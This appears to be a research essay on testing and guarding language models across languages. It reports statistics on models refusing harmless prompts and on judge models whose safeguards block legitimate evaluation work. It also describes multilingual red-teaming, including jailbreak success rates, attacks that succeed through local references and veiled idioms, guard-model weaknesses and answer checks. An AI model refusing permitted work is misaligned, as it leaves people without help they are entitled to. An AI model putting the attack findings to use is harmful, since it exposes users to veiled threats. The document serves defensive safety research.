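Language models often refuse to translate harmful examples. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, get around this by separating a request into a harmless frame and the few words that make it harmful. A model replaces those words with a labelled gap, such as "illicit substance". It translates the frame and then fills the gap with a harmful or harmless term in the target language. Where it suits the frame, the term can be specific to a country, such as the name of an extremist group there. The researchers produced test prompts in English and 59 other languages, and training prompts in 44 languages.

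They trained models in two stages. In the first, a model learned from examples of refusals and helpful answers. In the second, it learned to prefer the better of its own answers. The table gives the results for four models before and after both stages:

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals on OR-Bench | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
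| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

OR-Bench separately tests whether models refuse harmless prompts. The researchers' judge model classified about 20% of the benchmark's prompts as harmful, so the ideal refusal rate is above zero.

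All four models gave fewer harmful answers, but they also solved 7 to 16 percentage points fewer maths problems. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data in their training mix may have caused this drop. Both Apertus models refused fewer harmless prompts, while Olmo refused about seven times as many. After the first stage alone, Olmo had refused 28.4% of them and Llama 14.1%, so the second stage reduced these refusals.

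The drop in attack success is probably the result that most favors the method, because the test prompts came from the same template method as the training prompts, though from different English originals. On PolyTox, a separate toxicity test, two of the four models improved and the other two got slightly worse. Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as those in it, but these are averages, so some individual languages may have got worse.

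Speakers of 11 languages also reviewed a sample. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, and they often disagreed because a softened version still seemed harmful to them. If they are right, some of the refusals in the table were correct, and training on such examples could teach a model to answer requests that a local reader would find alarming.

Local references made attacks less successful against most of the leading models tested, as Korean names did in *ROK-FORTRESS*. But the local and generic versions often succeeded on different requests. When the researchers kept the wording of the frame fixed, fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. Local references therefore belong in a test even if they don't make it harder on average.

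The method depends on finding harmful words to remove. A code word can fill a gap if the list of local references includes it. "Your brother is going to break his pipe this evening" contains no harmful word, so the method has nothing to remove.

### What native speakers judge

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) employed many more people, with three native-speaking annotators and a coordinator for each of its ten African languages. Grok 3, a language model, wrote local scenarios in English, along with harmful and harmless requests for each. Google Translate translated them, and the annotators reviewed the translations.

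Three native speakers labelled each prompt safe or unsafe, but their instructions were to judge safety from the English version and to use the version in their own language only to assess the translation. So their knowledge of how people in Senegal or Ethiopia hint at violence had little chance to affect the labels.

The guide tells annotators to focus on intent rather than topic. It also lists phrases such as "step-by-step", "without getting caught" and "secretly" as possible signs of an unsafe prompt, and tells annotators to choose "unsafe" when they are unsure. One of the five instructions used to test the models repeats both pieces of advice. The phrases may help identify explicit requests, but a veiled threat is unlikely to contain them, and a harmless request for help secretly planning a birthday party might. Choosing "unsafe" in doubtful cases lowers the risk of missing an unsafe prompt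 but causes more false alarms.

After Azime and colleagues asked annotators in languages with lower agreement to review their work, all three annotators agreed on 98.8% of the safe-or-unsafe labels on average. This makes the collection a dependable test of clear cases, but it also suggests that few of its messages have a doubtful meaning.

The data did improve safety in African languages. A classifier with only 270 million parameters, trained partly on this collection, performed competitively with much larger models. Azime and colleagues also trained small general models on pairs of prompts and suitable responses. A judge model then rated their answers in the African languages from 0 to 100:

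| Model | Safety: before → after | Cultural understanding: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Earth | 50.3 → 68.7 | 44.0 → 43.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.5 → 73.9 | 58.2 → 47.8 |

After training, AfriqueQwen handled risk better, but its score for cultural understanding fell by about ten points. Perhaps it learned to give standard refusals that ignore the local details of a request. A developer who measured only safety would have missed the drop.

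A developer could also use a strong general model as the check instead of a specialised guard model. In the African languages, closed models from large developers made fewer errors of both kinds than the guard models. On Joshi and colleagues' own test, however, their guard model with 8 billion parameters scored slightly higher than a general Llama model with 405 billion. The two results are compatible because their guard had trained on the policy and languages of that test. For Hausa or Wolof, the general model may be the better choice, though it costs more to run on every message.

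### Interpreting a message before judging it

One way to address hidden meaning directly is to have a model work out what a message means before deciding whether it is harmful. For *Ton frère va casser sa pipe ce soir*, the model would state the literal reading (the brother will break his pipe), the likely intended one (he will die) and its confidence in each. It would then use both readings to judge the harm.

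The confidence estimates can go into a simple formula:

P(harm) = sum over readings of P(reading) × P(harm, given that reading)

Suppose the model gives the idiom a probability of 90% and estimates that 30% of such messages are threats, the rest being bad news or tactless jokes. It gives the literal reading 10%, and only 1% of messages about broken pipes are threats. Then:

P(harm) = 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 27.1%

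Whether to flag the message depends on the costs. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging is worthwhile when:

P(harm) > F / (F + M)

If a missed threat is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is one in six, or about 17%, and the system flags the message. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the message passes. With only the literal translation, the estimate would have been 1%, and the message would have passed at either threshold.

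A maintained glossary of local usage could supply meanings the model doesn't know. Models understood far more when Ye and colleagues explained each idiom, and when de Kock and colleagues supplied example posts and fuller instructions. Neither test measured safety labels, so the results don't show how many more threats a safety check would catch with a glossary.

The lists of local references that Neuwinger and colleagues generated for each language could be a starting point, but they cover groups, events, institutions and concepts, so someone would still have to add idioms and code words.

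Letting a model reason before it gives a label has had mixed results. Joshi and colleagues tested six models that can either reason first or answer at once. With reasoning, all six got better at labelling requests, by about 1 to 4 points of F1, but worse at labelling answers, by about 1 to 6 points. The models weren't told to separate literal from intended meaning, so these results are only a rough guide to whether such instructions would help.

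Azime and colleagues trained two models to state a safety label and a risk category before replying. In the African languages, both models received lower safety ratings than copies trained on plain responses. Tiny Aya Earth was rated slightly lower, at 66.4 against 68.7. AfriqueQwen fell to 38.5, well below its rating before any safety training. A label is much less informative than an interpretation, but this result is a reason to test an added step before relying on it.

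Interpretation could also reduce false alarms, since a model that explains *matar el gusanillo* as having a snack is unlikely to flag it. But a model told to look for hidden meanings may also find them in ordinary messages, as Gemini apparently did in Wan and colleagues' test. A glossary can make this worse if a check treats each entry as the word's only meaning, much as Meta's old rule treated *shaheed* as praise. An entry for "ice" should therefore include the drink as well as the drug, with examples of both.

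Writing out an interpretation takes longer than producing a single label, and someone has to keep the glossary current. A developer could save time by interpreting only messages that contain a listed expression or get an uncertain score from a faster check. But messages with an unlisted idiom would then go uninterpreted if the faster check confidently rated them harmless.

### Checking the answer as well

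A check on the answer gives the system another chance, because the main model may reply to a veiled question in plain words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the request check misses 60% of the harmful idiomatic requests that the main model would answer. Of the answers to those it missed, 80% are explicit and 20% keep the idiom. The answer check catches 85% of the explicit answers and 20% of the others, so in total it catches:

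0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 72%

The share of requests that gets past both checks is then 0.60 × 0.28, or about 17%, instead of 60%. Most of this improvement depends on the main model answering explicitly. If only 20% of the answers were explicit, the answer check would catch 33%, and about 40% of requests would get past both.

Existing guard models may not be good enough at judging answers to achieve this. PolyGuardPrompts labels both requests and answers, and 10 of the 11 guard configurations that Joshi and colleagues compared scored lower on answers. Their own final model had an F1 score of 79.3 on requests and 72.9 on answers. F1 depends on the share of examples that are harmful, so part of the difference may come from the test. Some guard models don't check answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* handles only requests, and its developers plan to add answers in later releases.

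A strong general model can judge answers too, but it may refuse to read them. Azime and colleagues ran into this when choosing a judge for their African-language tests. These are the shares of judgments that failed or that the judge's own safeguards blocked:

| Judge | Harmful prompts, English | Harmful prompts, African languages | Harmless prompts, English | Harmless prompts, African languages |
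|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The surrounding software needs a rule for handling missing verdicts, just as it does when a translator declines to translate. If it treated each missing verdict as a warning, Claude Fable 5 would cause about three times as many false alarms on harmless prompts in African languages as in English. Letting the answer through instead would be a problem with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which leaves far more harmful prompts without a verdict in African languages than in English.

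An answer check adds little when someone asks an assistant to correct the spelling in the message about the pipe, because the answer is the same threat with the spelling corrected.

Checking the reply also adds little when the system acts instead of replying. An assistant that can send e-mail may send a harmful message and report only "Done". The check then has to examine the proposed action before the system carries it out. This can be easier than judging the request when the action is explicit, as with a bank transfer, which has a named recipient and an exact amount. But an e-mail could still be as veiled as the instruction to send it.

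Checking answers also delays them. The system can hold back the whole answer until the check has finished, but users will notice the delay with long answers. It can instead check the text as the model writes it, but the user may then have read the first half before the harm becomes clear.

### Context and privacy

Giving a check the rest of the conversation can reduce both misses and false alarms. An earlier message giving the brother until tonight to pay would be a good reason to flag the message about the pipe, while one about hospital visiting hours would be a good reason not to.

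But the check then also receives the rest of the conversation, which may include a diagnosis, a debt or the names of relatives who never agreed to use the system. The exposure is greater if a person reviews flagged messages, as *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests for uncertain cases. Of the roughly 516 flags in the calculation for that guard model, about 426 were false alarms. If a reviewer opened the full conversation each time, more than 80% of the conversations would belong to people who had asked for nothing harmful. A false alarm can therefore expose a user's private information to a reviewer, even if the reviewer clears the user at once.

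A developer can limit the privacy risk by passing on only the earlier messages relevant to the latest one, and by deleting them after the check. Running the check on the user's own phone would avoid sending the conversation elsewhere for checking. Bansal and Mishra give privacy as one reason for building small guard models. But small models tend to know less, as Sabadin and colleagues' results for implicit hate suggest.

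Long conversations are also a technical problem, because a guard model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The *HaloGuard* report proposes dividing long inputs into overlapping sections and flagging the whole input if any section looks harmful. With sections of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), an input of 10,000 tokens needs about four separate judgments. This method finds explicit harm wherever it occurs, but the model judges each section alone, so it can't use a debt mentioned in the first section to interpret an idiom in the last.

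### Reviewers and fresh tests

Native speakers can supply the hidden meaning that translated data lacks, if their task allows it. In a review designed for this, they would first read the message in their own language, then explain what it means and who might say it, and only then label it. They could also write their own threats and harmless idioms instead of correcting translations of English ones.

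Such work is slow, expensive and unpleasant. Azime and colleagues recruited 30 annotators and ten coordinators, trained them, gave them trial tasks and offered support because the content was disturbing. They had a model write the prompts partly to spare people repeated exposure to such content. Asking native speakers to write threats removes that protection.

Native speakers don't necessarily know every community that uses their language well. Wolof reviewers judged 84.8% of the AfriGuard scenarios plausible, compared with at least 98.9% in every other group. Azime and colleagues report that the disputed scenarios included English-centred ideas and things too rare for the reviewers to know, and that the researchers found Facebook posts and articles supporting them. The right reviewer for a code word is someone who knows the group that uses it, like the sociologists who judged definitions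 of extremist terms for de Kock and colleagues.

Test sets also need regular renewal, because groups replace code words once outsiders learn them and developers may train on a public test, deliberately or not. If each language needs about 200 harmful idiomatic cases and as many harmless ones, a test in ten languages has 4,000 cases. With three reviewers per case, each complete renewal takes 12,000 judgments. A developer can reduce this work by replacing only part of the set each time, and can keep some cases private so that nobody trains on them. Outsiders then can't verify results on the private cases unless an independent assessor has access.

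Published reports on multilingual testing would let developers share some of this cost, but Yong and colleagues found few of them in 2025. Developers would need to report which languages they tested, who wrote the test cases, whether the cases include idioms and indirect threats, and how many harmless idioms the system flagged in each language. A list of languages alone isn't enough to judge how well a system handles hidden meaning, because a developer can cover 50 languages by translating the same explicit English requests.
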